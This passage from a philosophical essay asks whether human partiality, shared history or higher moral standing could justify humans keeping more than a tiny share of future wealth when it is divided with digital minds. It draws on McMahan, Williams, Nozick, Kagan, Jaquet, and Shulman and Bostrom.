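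Jeff McMahan, whose book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) is a standard work on the moral importance of species, is more sceptical still, and doubts that species membership matters in itself. If it did, he thinks, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for fellow humans than for others, and it would not lower the standard of treatment that outsiders can expect. Qi defends species loyalty in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism* but reaches a similar position, holding that belonging to the same species does create special obligations but denying that they entitle us to always count human interests above the comparable interests of other animals.

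A preference this slight makes almost no difference to the split. On the figures in the first table of the previous section, a human share of 0.01 per cent becomes enough once the economy is 100 times today's size. Counting human welfare 10 per cent extra raises that threshold only to 110 times. A preference that only breaks ties would not raise it at all. If humans are already rich and a further billion would do more good for digital minds, there is no tie to break, so loyalty to the species gives humans no ground for claiming the money.

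But how much the ranking limits partiality depends on what persons can claim simply as persons. If each can claim that others count their welfare equally, nearly every use of resources affects somebody's claim, and partiality for humans can only settle the rare exact ties. If persons can claim only safety, freedom and enough for a decent life, humans could give every existing digital mind all of that and might still have enormous wealth left over, which they could keep for their own kind without breaking the ranking. Someone who reasons this way can reject the split, but the rejection rests on a modest view of what we owe to strangers, and the bond with fellow humans only determines who gets the surplus.

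Associative duties, which people owe to members of their own group, usually require them to meet one another's needs. In a very rich economy, a 0.01 per cent share would be enough to meet human needs. The clearest duties to get someone as much as possible come from jobs, such as a lawyer's duty to a client. A delegate whom humans sent to bargain with digital minds might have such a duty to humans, but it would come from accepting the role, so a digital mind who accepted the role would have it too.

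Scheffler discussed an objection to associative duties that is especially strong here. Members of a rewarding group already enjoy its benefits, and if they also owe one another special help, outsiders both miss those benefits and get lower priority for aid. Shulman and Bostrom describe how, if people keep building digital minds for as long as it is profitable, competition could push the minds' wages down to the cost of running them, and their owners might routinely delete them to make room for newer models. If humans each had a thousand times today's average income, their bond with one another would be a weak reason to withhold help from such workers.

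### Survival and comfort

Pugh and colleagues allow partiality a bigger role when the whole of humanity is at stake. In the companion paper, they consider a choice between saving humanity and saving an advanced alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. They write that one may plausibly hold that saving humanity is still permissible, "at least up to a point", though they do not say where that point lies. They compare this choice to a person putting her family before the greater good.

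This is hard to reconcile with treating loyalty to humans as a tie-breaker. If that loyalty counts only when other considerations are evenly balanced, it cannot outweigh the greater value of the aliens. One possible answer is that the history and common enterprise that bind humans together, and give them a reason to be partial, continue when a stranger dies in a fire but end when humanity dies out. Someone could therefore hold that each human has only a slight claim on the others as a fellow human, while the continuation of humanity matters a great deal to all of them.

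The distinction matters when judging the options that Shulman and Bostrom compare. Partiality for the survival of humanity is a reason against giving super-beneficiaries everything, because humans would then die out. It isn't a reason against leaving humans 0.01 per cent once the economy is rich enough for that share to sustain everyone. In an economy only 100 times the present size, that share would keep about 80 million people at today's average standard of living. Humanity would survive, though most living humans might not. One doesn't need any loyalty to the species to object to this, since those who died would be persons with claims of their own.

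Much of the case for the split concerns digital minds that do not yet exist, which makes partiality easier to defend. Pugh and colleagues point out that a being is not harmed by never being created, so a decision about which beings to create need not set humans' interests against the claims of other persons. Even a weak reason may then be enough to justify not creating a being. Pugh and colleagues accept that partiality can justify refusing to replace humans with superior successors, even if the replacement would be better from an impartial standpoint. By the same reasoning, humans could decline to create a vast digital population, though this argument would no longer apply once the minds existed.

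Partiality towards our own species also does not protect humanity from slow change. Pugh and colleagues compare the species to a person, using a theory of personal identity that Derek Parfit discussed. On that theory, an old man can be the same person as a boy he no longer remembers, so long as overlapping memories and intentions connect them through the years between. A species could likewise change completely while each generation remained continuous with the last. In their view, partiality allows people to resist sudden and radical transformations. It would give them little reason to object if humans moved into digital form over many generations, with families, languages and traditions intact.

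### Race, sex and strangers

If people may favour others for belonging to their species, why may they not favour others for belonging to their race or sex? On the pier, nobody could defend saving one person instead of two by saying that the one was white, or male, like the rescuer. Nor does it help that the principle of favouring one's own species applies to everybody alike. LaFollette notes in *Morality and Personal Relationships* that a racist's principle can be perfectly general too, and that the racist may sincerely say it would apply to her if her skin were a different colour.

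Cottingham answers that racial and sexual favouritism fail his test. He thinks the evidence suggests that people have more opportunity to flourish in societies that give it up, so it has no place in a good plan for human life. Pugh and colleagues object that this answer relies on how societies happen to work. If racial discrimination did help people to flourish, Cottingham would apparently have to allow it. They mention two ways to repair the answer. One could try to show that racist attitudes are bad for human life by their very nature, or one could drop the appeal to welfare and ask whether the relationship has value for its own sake.

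Cottingham's test has a further limitation in a world with digital minds, because it considers only what makes *human* lives go well. A rule under which humans kept everything might meet that standard very well and still leave digital minds miserable, much as a rule that suited an empire's citizens could ruin its subjects. If the test counted everyone's flourishing, it would no longer favour a human bond over any other, and one would have to consider how loyalty among humans affected everyone else.

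The appeal to a valuable relationship doesn't cleanly separate species from race either. McMahan thinks that sharing a species can hardly matter more than sharing a race, since both are biological relations of much the same kind. Pugh and colleagues reply that their argument concerns shared history, not biology as such. But members of a race can also share a history. Descendants of enslaved people may share a past of resistance and great cultural achievement, and many would see nothing wrong in the solidarity it inspires. Hurka's account seems to justify that solidarity, but not solidarity among slaveholders' descendants as such. On this account, then, some racial loyalties can be justified and others not, depending on the group's history. Loyalty to humanity has to be judged in the same way, and the relevant history would include how humans have treated other animals.

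McMahan argues that favouring our own species may also dull our sensitivity to the lives of other sentient beings. He compares it to nationalism, in which solidarity at home often draws on an unflattering contrast with foreigners. This practical worry remains even if a small degree of partiality is legitimate, because people who are allowed to do slightly more for their own group are seldom careful to stay within that limit.

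Most humans are strangers to one another. Pugh and colleagues concede that having the same biology does not amount to a valuable relationship, so they turn to Hurka and to history in a "more generic sense". Brewer-Davis's account casts doubt on that generic sense of history. If shared history matters because people influence one another, then two people on opposite sides of the world who have never affected each other have little of the kind of history that matters.

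The comparison with nations may even undermine the fire case. Partiality to fellow citizens seems out of place in many emergencies where one must choose whom to save, and few would think a lifeguard entitled to rescue a compatriot first. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* explains this by arguing that friendship and family generally justify partiality across all sorts of situations, while nationality justifies it only in some. If the bond among humans resembles nationality, Pugh and colleagues may be wrong that it gives a rescuer a reason to choose the human in the fire.

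National loyalty has a natural place in the sharing of public resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states are far more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would gain more. Dividing resources between humans and digital minds resembles this, but on Hurka's account the welfare state is justified because citizens built it together. Humanity has no common treasury, and digital minds might one day pay into the same national treasuries as humans. By that standard, a digital worker whose taxes had helped keep a country's hospitals open for thirty years would have a better claim to be a fellow national than a human abroad.

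### Is shared history the real reason?

A direct defence of speciesism holds that species membership matters in itself. An indirect defence appeals to a feature that goes along with it, such as intelligence. The usual reply to an indirect defence is to find a human who lacks the feature or an animal that has it. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (2024), François Jaquet, a philosopher at the University of Strasbourg, aims to refute all indirect defences at once.

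Jaquet imagines a planet with two races of aliens, one hairy and happy, the other bald and sad, and supposes for the sake of argument that the interests of sad people count for more. That would justify favouring the bald aliens because they are sad, but not because they are bald, even though the same individuals would benefit either way. He concludes that a feature can justify discrimination only when the discrimination is based on that feature. Speciesism, as he defines it, is unequal treatment caused by species membership, so only species membership could justify it. He argues that it cannot, because species membership is merely a biological property and therefore morally irrelevant.

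Jaquet does not discuss shared history, but his principle applies to the argument from it. Someone who favours humans because they are human, and who mentions thirty thousand years of art and science only when challenged, has not justified what she does. Pugh and colleagues can answer that they never defended favouring humans as such. They explicitly deny that membership of a species *per se* has value, and they ask people to be partial to those with whom they share a certain past. Jaquet admits that his argument has no force against someone who really does switch from one ground to another. But he adds that if the feeling that humans come first is a response to species, and species is irrelevant, the feeling is poor evidence for any principle that philosophers construct to fit it. The same doubt applies to the intuition that one may save the human from the fire.

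Digital minds could help distinguish loyalty to a shared history from attachment to the species itself. Jaquet allows people to use one feature as a stand-in for another that is harder to observe, as long as they are ready to drop the stand-in when it stops tracking what they care about. Species is now a perfect stand-in for the history that Pugh and colleagues describe, because all humans and nobody else took part in it. That could change if digital minds come to take part too. Someone loyal to the shared past would then want to know which digital minds belong to it, so someone who keeps excluding them all without asking was probably attached to the species from the start.

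### Whether digital minds can belong

Some digital minds would clearly have the history. A whole brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, including its memories, would remember a human childhood. The case is more mixed for a system that learned to speak and reason from human writing. Its abilities come from human culture, but it had no part in creating that culture. A newborn child had no part in creating it either, so the remaining difference is that the child descends biologically from the people who did. Adoption suggests that this difference matters little, since parents have full duties to an adopted son with whom they share no recent ancestors. If descent from early humans is still essential, the argument again relies on the biological relation that McMahan compared to race.

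The forward-looking argument would admit some digital minds and exclude others. Pugh and colleagues describe an enterprise that depends on specifically human traits and interests. A digital mind that liked the same jokes as humans and mourned its friends could join in, but many digital minds might not. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to vary so much that some would differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. They think our duties to very different minds could differ from our duties to humans without objectionable discrimination. They do not extend this claim to emulations, or to minds whose differences give them greater needs or higher moral status.

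Humans might also have a bond with digital minds that they lack with human strangers, because humans created those minds. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), consider AI systems that are like humans in every morally relevant way. They argue that we would owe such systems, if anything, more than we ordinarily owe human strangers, because their creators would be responsible for their existence and, to a large extent, for whether they were happy or wretched. They compare these obligations to those of a parent to a child, or of a god to its creatures. They reject the idea that such beings would be in our debt for their existence and that we could therefore treat them worse than we treat each other.

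The comparison with parents supports a duty to provide for digital minds, but much less clearly a duty to hand over 99.99 per cent of everything. Parents owe their children a decent start but may keep their house. The duty also falls first on the creators. A company that launches a billion minds has obligations to them that a farmer in another country, who neither built them nor profited, does not obviously share. The duty may even be a reason to create fewer minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could produce babies every few minutes, societies might require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, and that a similar rule could apply to digital minds. People who had to pay in advance would create fewer minds, so humans would face fewer claims on what they own.

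Everyday contact is another source of special ties. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that we may give more consideration to beings closely integrated into our communities than to remote strangers. Most people seem to need this principle to defend the way states now restrict aid. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would not exclude digital minds who worked as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. A widower might talk every evening to a digital companion who knew his late wife. Brewer-Davis's test of mutual influence and Kolodny's test of shared history would both favour the companion over a human on the other side of the world.

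Creation and contact would tie humans closely to only some digital minds. In a population of many trillions, much of it running at great speed and perhaps in distant parts of the solar system, almost all the minds would be ones that no human had ever met. Humans would owe nearly all of them what they owe to strangers who are persons. Creation and contact therefore don't establish that digital minds should receive nearly everything. They do remove the clear boundary between humans and digital minds that a defender of human privilege needs, because some digital minds would have a strong claim to special concern, while most, like most humans, would have little.

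Special duties run in both directions. Grown children owe something to the parents who raised them, even when the parents have become slow and expensive to care for, and digital minds might come to have a similar duty to the humans who made them and treated them well. This duty could matter more to humans than their loyalty to each other, since it would still give them a claim when digital minds ran most institutions. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold human privileges, which they liken to the protection that societies give to the elderly and other minorities whose care is costly. They see a difficulty in designing minds to agree, since people raise their children to honour their parents, but many would object to a couple who altered an embryo's genes to guarantee it. They think the digital case may be different, partly because programmers have no natural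 default and must give a new mind some preferences. However, if that preference is all that ties digital minds to humans, it is not a duty that grew out of a relationship, and digital minds that had been badly treated would have good reason to ask why they should honour it.

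## Is being human a reason to come first, with nothing further behind it?

Shared history, common achievements and mutual influence are all possible explanations of why species membership matters. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people need no such explanation. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a lecture published three years after his death, he defended the ordinary habit of treating "it's a human being" as a reason in itself.

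### Important to whom?

Williams thinks there is no scale on which human beings have some definite importance in the universe. Things matter or fail to matter from somebody's point of view, and so far we know of no point of view on human life except our own. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch assumed that humans had such an importance and thought it was high. Luther thought that humans were hideously fallen, but he still believed that their fall was a central concern of God's. According to Williams, people who conclude from the size of the universe that human life is insignificant share the assumption, because they imagine a scale on which humans score almost nothing.

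People who put humans first need only believe that humans are more important *to us*. They can therefore reject the charge that they must believe humans are more important than other creatures in some absolute sense. Someone who wants a larger human share than the split provides doesn't have to claim that an hour of happiness is worth more in a human than in a digital mind.

But the absence of a cosmic scale is no reason to favour humans either. In his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger points out that people who judge that humans are not more important are also judging from a human point of view. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams but reaches a similar position, that personists, who give weight to capacities such as self-awareness instead of species, have the same grounding for their values as humanists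 have for theirs.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imagined being who knows of all suffering and cares about all of it equally, which critics of speciesism use to correct human bias. He thinks that taking on every creature's suffering at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for his work on animals, and Julian Savulescu both replied that this applies only to an observer who ignores happiness. Grau answers that no sane being could bear so much pain, whatever joys came with it. Singer and Savulescu seem to have the stronger case. A hospital administrator can allocate beds fairly without feeling every patient's pain, and people who divide resources between humans and digital minds could likewise follow an impartial rule.

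### The comparison with racism

A second charge is that a preference without a reason is mere prejudice, and that "because she's human" explains no more than "because he's white". Williams replies that racists and sexists have rarely relied on the bare fact of race or sex. Some discriminated without giving any justification. When they had to give one, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weak, which was false and helped to keep the system going.

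Favouring humans works differently, he argues. People openly support human rights, and when they hear that human beings are in danger, they act on that fact alone. Humans have language, literature and technology, but it is hard to see what these have to do with whether we may eat other animals or spray insects. Claiming that a world with literature is simply better than one without would bring back the cosmic scale.

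Savulescu, whose 2010 critique Grau discusses, objects that the difference is an accident. Racists could treat race as a bare reason, and humanists could invent rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and had admitted that the difference does not prove that favouring humans is no prejudice. That defends Williams's description, but Savulescu's example is still a problem, because few people would think better of racists who offered no excuses and said only that white people mattered more to them.

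Williams's contrast between other animals and people of other races matters more for digital minds. Other animals cannot ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about people of colour is already prejudiced, because they have their own views about how to live with him. Digital minds that could argue and object would be in the same position as other people, so this part of the defence would not cover them. Williams similarly says that anyone who thought the only question about intelligent aliens was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

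### The benevolent visitors

Williams ends the lecture by imagining encounters with aliens. If they want to destroy us, he finds the case ethically easy, and we defend ourselves. He then imagines aliens who are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live very closely with us. In the case he develops furthest, they are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and have much more successful experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species, or too much cultural independence, is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

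Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to Basque separatists. They act out of loyalty to their species, or identification with it, and he thinks people already act on that loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. People have never had to state it explicitly, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to *its* species in reply.

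Some philosophers hold that the correct moral principles are ones any rational being could share. Williams doubts that such principles would tell humans and aliens how to live together. The two might be so different that the best they could do was sign a non-aggression pact and live at a distance. If they did live together, the shared principles might not protect human peculiarities, and then the collaborators would be right. Fair-minded and farsighted aliens might even conclude that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone. Collaborators who were reluctant to agree could not be sure their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. At that point, Williams writes, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

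Singer replies, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever recommend removing humanity, but says that if one did, and was right, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu suggests that self-interest might justify resistance even where morality does not. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could justify resistance *morally*. Singer does answer Williams's question, but he accepts the conclusion that Williams meant as a reason to doubt universal principles. Grau suspects that the two sides have different sensibilities and that argument will never fully reconcile them.

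### Who counts as human, and how much it counts

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary. On his account, being human is a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and neither matters morally. He imagines that half the human population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. Most people would probably not mind much, and he infers that species does not matter to them.

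Grau replies that people care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and already full of moral meaning. The silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell, discussing a similar case, prefers to say that we would accept more than one species as moral persons.

Grau's reply keeps the human boundary from being arbitrary by changing where it falls. If people made of silicon can be human in the everyday sense, a brain emulation who remembers her childhood and misses her sister might be human too, and "she's one of us" would be a reason to help her. A program that ran as a million identical copies and had no body, family or lifespan would fit the everyday concept much less well. So the reason Williams defends may favour some digital minds, although it excludes others.

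Another objection is that people care what a being is like, as well as whether it is human. Hettinger makes the same point as Pugh and colleagues about an unconscious human in a burning building, and Savulescu cites the practice of disconnecting feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state. Grau doubts that this practice shows that nobody values the patient's life, and he borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has none of the capacities of a person, yet we treat it as we do because it is human. This is good evidence that being human matters in itself to most people. But respect for the dead usually takes few resources, so it is weak evidence about how much of an economy humans may claim.

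The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya also thinks that being human is ethically relevant. His *Humanism* (2018) argues that we have a reason to care about humans that does not extend to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. This view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is hard to do if worth depends on mental capacities. But Setiya compares humans with other animals, which do not bargain over how wealth is divided. To justify a larger human share, a similar reason would have to favour humans over beings who can reason as well as we can.

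Jeff McMahan, whose doctoral thesis Williams supervised, found the lecture disappointing. In a memoir called *Bernard Williams*, he objects that Williams never asks how strong a bond shared humanity is. McMahan thinks it is a weak one, like shared race. He also argues that a special bond among humans might strengthen our reasons to benefit humans, but would do almost nothing to weaken our reasons not to harm nonhumans. Similarly, a parent has a much stronger reason to help her own child than a stranger's, but her reason not to kill the stranger's child is hardly weaker than her reason not to kill her own.

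Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, replies that critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood the lecture, and she connects it with Williams's criticisms of moral theory. If Williams doubted that ethics can be a system for measuring reasons against each other, he had a reason to leave shared humanity off McMahan's scale. Grau similarly defends the claim that being human can matter but declines to say when or how much. He allows that a non-human animal might in some circumstances have a status equal to or higher than a human's. A philosopher can reasonably leave these questions open, but people who must divide resources between humans and digital minds have to decide how much being human matters.

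McMahan's distinction between harming and failing to benefit matters to how wealth is split between humans and digital minds. If humans keep the wealth from asteroids that nobody owns, they fail to benefit digital minds, and partiality can help justify this. If humans seize wealth that digital minds have earned by their own work, that is much closer to harm, and loyalty to other humans is hardly an excuse. Digital minds that took people's houses and savings would be in the wrong for the same reason, however loyal they were to one another.

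### Resisting displacement, or claiming the wealth

Williams doesn't say how much weight human interests should get relative to those of other beings, and the resisters in his story aren't asking for such a weighting. They want to keep existing and to remain recognisably human. Anyone moved by Williams's question therefore has a strong reason to oppose option B, which would leave humans nothing to live on.

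Option C has more in common with the non-aggression pact, under which two very different kinds of being leave each other alone, than with the story of the visitors. Under C, nobody removes or re-educates humans, and in a large enough economy people can spend their share on keeping up whatever peculiarities they like. Shulman and Bostrom also hope that people will agree to C in advance, whereas the visitors never ask.

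The comparison with the Basques suggests the same reading. A Basque who defends the language and self-government of the Basque Country is loyal without claiming most of Spain's wealth. Her cause needs money for schools, courts and broadcasting, but past some point another billion euros would not help it. If loyalty to humanity is like this, it supports a minimum human share, perhaps a generous one, but no claim on the rest.

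Someone could try to draw a stronger conclusion from loyalty by treating it as extra weight on human welfare, as Williams's remark that human beings are more important to us suggests. But on the model with a fixed human population, any finite weight still favours accepting the split once the economy is large enough. A collective human claim to, say, a tenth of everything would rule out C at any level of wealth, but loyalty to a group does not establish such a claim, just as loyalty to the Basque Country does not settle what fraction of Spain's income should go there.

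Williams's theory of reasons also limits the claim. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates her, could lead her to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to. Grau replies that a person's motivations include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion, which reflection can change, so indifferent parents might well come to have such a reason. He adds that if some reasons hold whatever people care about, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. On Williams's view, however, someone who feels no special loyalty to her species, and would not acquire any by reflecting, has no reason of this kind to object when humans accept a 0.01 per cent share.

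But the hardest visitors to answer are those who would manage humans, and C could lead to that. If digital minds held 99.99 per cent of resources, they might run the courts, the news and the schools, and decide that some human customs were destabilising. A resister should therefore care a great deal about who governs humans under C. A larger human share would help to the extent that it made humans more independent, but a treaty that digital minds reliably kept might help more.

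### If digital minds have a side too

Williams could leave loyalty to the species unexamined for most of his lecture because no other creature could give the same reason for favouring its own kind. Digital minds could, and if humans may say "she's one of us", so may they. Without a cosmic point of view, there is no way to settle whose "us" is the right one. A human who relies on this reason alone can explain to other humans why they should keep more, but has given digital minds no reason to agree.

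Robert Nozick suggested a principle that accepts this symmetry in "About Mammals and People", his 1983 review of Tom Regan's book *The Case for Animal Rights*. He was looking for a reason to give more weight to humans with severe mental impairments than to animals with similar abilities. He wrote that perhaps creatures of every species may legitimately give their own kind "more weight than a neutral view would grant them". Milburn (2018), in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan*, notes that Nozick admitted his arguments for favouring one's species were weak. They relied on the idea that human lives belong to a rich background of history, achievement and family ties, and that animal lives belong to a different one. Nozick also worried that scoundrels could escape criticism by saying that some differences are too complicated to state.

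Nozick's principle protects humans better than one that ranks beings by ability. He had argued years earlier that if we may eat animals because we are smarter, alien visitors who were smarter than us by the same margin could eat us. Under the 1983 principle, such visitors could give each other extra weight but would still have to give us some. The principle also assumes that there is a neutral view from which such partiality departs, which Williams would question. Nozick does not say how much extra weight beings may give their own kind.

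A little arithmetic shows what happens if both sides use the permission equally. Let *H* be total human welfare and *D* total digital welfare. Humans count human welfare *w* times as heavily as digital welfare, so they want the division with the highest *wH* + *D*. Digital minds favour their own kind just as strongly, so they want the highest *H* + *wD*. An arbitrator who gave equal weight to the two sides' valuations would add them up:

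(*wH* + *D*) + (*H* + *wD*) = (1 + *w*)(*H* + *D*).

The factor 1 + *w* is the same for every division, so the two preferences cancel and the arbitrator would choose the same division as someone with no favourites.

This is a poor result for humans. Suppose the economy is 10,000 times the size of today's, and again that human welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption and that a year of digital life needs a hundredth of what an average human now consumes. C then gives each human exactly today's average consumption. If *w* is 1,000 on both sides, humans would like ten times that amount each, and digital minds would like each human to have a hundred-thousandth of it. The arbitrator would settle on a hundredth of today's average, which is far too little to live on. C therefore gives humans a hundred times as much here as mutual partiality would justify.

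Real parties would bargain, and the outcome would depend on what each could get without a deal. While humans own the companies and the hardware and can decide whether to create digital minds at all, they can insist on much more than the arbitrator would give them. If digital minds later held the power, they would choose C in this economy only if they valued human welfare a hundred times as highly as their own. Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist whom Williams quotes, said that the tiger who attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Nozick's principle is compatible with a fight like that, in which both sides are in the right, as well as with a treaty. Under it, neither side can demand on principle that the other give up its loyalty. To reach a negotiated division, both sides also need something to lose in a fight and some shared commitment to keeping agreements.

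People's sympathies might change if power moved from humans to digital minds. Williams remarks that many critically minded people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. While humans own nearly everything, "Stand up for human beings" would sound to such people like the slogan of a privileged caste. Once digital minds were the great majority and held most of the wealth, the same slogan would sound like a minority asking for protection, and loyalty among digital minds would look more suspect. Someone who judges this way may think that humans should accept a small share now but would be entitled to defend it fiercely later.

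Digital minds may not form a single side. Nozick's principle is about species, and digital minds would not be one. An emulation might feel closer to its human relatives than to a logistics program, and a program with a billion copies might be loyal mainly to its copies. Developers could also design digital minds to side with humans, or with the developers themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom want people to settle the division early, perhaps before any digital minds exist. In that case all the negotiators would be human, though some would speak up for humanity and others for beings yet to come, as Williams's resisters and collaborators do. Digital minds would inherit an agreement that humans had made about them. If Nozick is right that they may favour their own kind, they would be free to want its terms changed, and humans would need a reason other than loyalty to humans to persuade them to keep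 it.

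## Could humans have a higher moral standing than digital minds?

If humans had higher moral standing than digital minds, digital minds would have a reason to accept a smaller share, because a fair-minded digital judge would have to recognise the difference too. Loyalty among humans gives digital minds no such reason. Anyone arguing that humans have higher standing must identify something that humans have and digital minds lack, and show why it should count for so much.

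### Equal interests

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that people ignore or discount the interests of other animals merely because the animals are not human, and that this bias resembles racism and sexism. He proposed that equal interests should count equally, whoever has them. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2022), gives the example of Hugh, who enjoys Chopin, and Pete, a pig who enjoys wallowing in mud. If both gain the same amount of well-being, their interests are equal, and a speciesist gives Hugh's more weight because he is human.

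Singer's principle of equal consideration gives humans the same weight as digital minds that have feelings, a weight of 1. Someone who also wants to maximise total welfare will then accept a tiny human share in a very rich economy. But one can give every being the same status without wanting to maximise the total, for example by believing in property rights or in helping the worst off first.

The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. Kagan (2015), also titled *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, argued that Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. As Jaquet reconstructs the objection, the principle's plausibility depends on what "like" means. If like interests are those that matter equally to the well-being of whoever has them, the principle seems to have exceptions. For example, if two prisoners are equally miserable, but one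 is innocent and the other is serving a just sentence for a horrible crime, many people think the innocent prisoner's pain matters more. If like interests are instead those that are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle is hard to deny, but it leaves open which features are relevant, and being human could be one of them.

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replied that Kagan had misconstrued him and that he meant interests of equal size. He also pointed out that equal consideration can justify punishment, since punishing the guilty deters people from harming future victims. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan's example concerns how much deserved pain matters, not whether to punish. He adds that most people give extra weight to the interests of the worse off and of their own children. More fundamentally, he argues that an argument that starts from the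 principle that equal interests always count equally assumes what it needs to prove, because speciesists by definition deny that principle.

The word "prejudice" is also disputed. Kagan took it to mean holding a view on evidence that one would reject as inadequate elsewhere. He thinks that even a plant has an interest in being watered, and he sees nothing but intuition behind Singer's choice to count only the interests of sentient beings. If Singer may rely on that intuition, a speciesist may apparently rely on one about humans. Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, objects to this account of prejudice, and Singer says that he never accused speciesists of reasoning badly, only of breaking the principle of equal consideration.

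Kagan's point leaves room for someone who, after careful thought, simply finds it evident that human welfare counts for more than digital welfare. But that intuition may be unreliable, because people formed their sense of who counts in a world without digital minds. Jaquet warns that views about how much animals count are especially suspect, because most people are already speciesists. Intuitions about digital minds, which nobody has yet met, are unlikely to be more reliable.

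Jaquet's own objection, which does not depend on Singer's principle, is that species is a merely biological property. He means a property that we have because we have bodies and that implies nothing about our minds, such as skin colour, eye colour or the shape of our feet. He argues that beings who differ only in such properties deserve equal consideration for their equal interests. He counts species among these properties because there are humans at almost every level of mental ability.

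Jaquet thinks parenthood is only an apparent exception, because adoption shows that having taken on the role of parent is what matters. Similarly, age matters as a sign of maturity. If doctors could move a twenty-year-old's mind into a ten-year-old's body, the resulting person should be allowed to vote.

### Carbon and silicon

Being made of living cells seems to be just another biological feature. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They argue that rejecting this principle would be like embracing racism, because substrate lacks moral significance for the same reason skin colour does. Bostrom had earlier called the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism" in *Ethical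 Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001).

Their companion principle is that two beings with the same functioning and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. People already accept this about each other. Even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Creators may have special duties to the minds they make, but those duties do not change the minds' moral status.

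Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious. Someone who thinks that only living brains can feel doesn't violate the principle about substrate, because on that view a human and a program never have the same experience. The principle rules out the narrower view that a program could feel exactly what a human feels and still count for less.

The case for equal treatment is clearest for an emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories and feelings. Most digital minds would have no human counterpart, so the principles would not settle their status. The No-Relevant-Difference Argument of Schwitzgebel and Garza is similarly limited. They hold that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain it, and that there could be AI systems that do not differ from humans in any relevant way. This establishes equal standing for some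 possible digital minds, but those that do differ have to be considered separately.

Speed is one such difference. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would have about 17 minutes of experience in each second of clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that subjective time should be used when the length of an experience matters. Measuring this upload's pain by clock time would divide its claims by a thousand, which has the same effect as setting *w* at 1,000. That choice of unit would amount to a very strong preference for humans, and it is hard to defend. A long illness is worse than a short one because the patient lives through more of it, and an upload that suffers for 17 minutes of its own time lives through all 17 minutes.

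### Persons

Perhaps humans have a higher moral standing because of the kind of mind they usually have. Personism gives more weight to the interests of persons, meaning beings of any species that are self-aware and at least minimally rational. In a lecture reported on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Kagan used the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks he matters less because of that. Kagan concluded that most people who rank humans above animals are personists and only look like speciesists.

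The philosopher James Rachels, whom Jaquet quotes, drew a similar lesson from Eando Binder's story "The Teacher from Mars". The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human, and his pupils on Earth torment him. Rachels thought it obvious that having a different sort of body does not justify treating him with less respect. A digital mind that is a person is in the same position as Superman and the teacher. Personism therefore gives it the same standing as a human, so a personist cannot reject the split on the ground that humans matter more.

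Equal standing does not by itself justify leaving humans 0.01 per cent of resources, though. If every person should have an equal share, humans can claim more than that unless digital persons outnumber them by about 10,000 to one.

Personism also gives less protection to digital minds that are not persons, and these might be the cheapest way to produce welfare. Shulman and Bostrom consider that a mind's capacity for welfare might grow more slowly than the cost of building it. The largest total welfare would then come from vast numbers of tiny minds, perhaps no more complex than an insect's. A personist who counted a human's welfare ten times as heavily as the same welfare in such a mind would still accept a 0.01 per cent share for humans, on the earlier figures, once the economy was more than 1,000 times its present size. A personist who gave persons absolute priority would reject a digital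 sector made up of such minds as long as more resources could benefit any person. But this personist would be just as happy to see the money go to digital persons as to humans, so spending the 99.99 per cent on digital persons would answer the objection.

### Those who could have been persons

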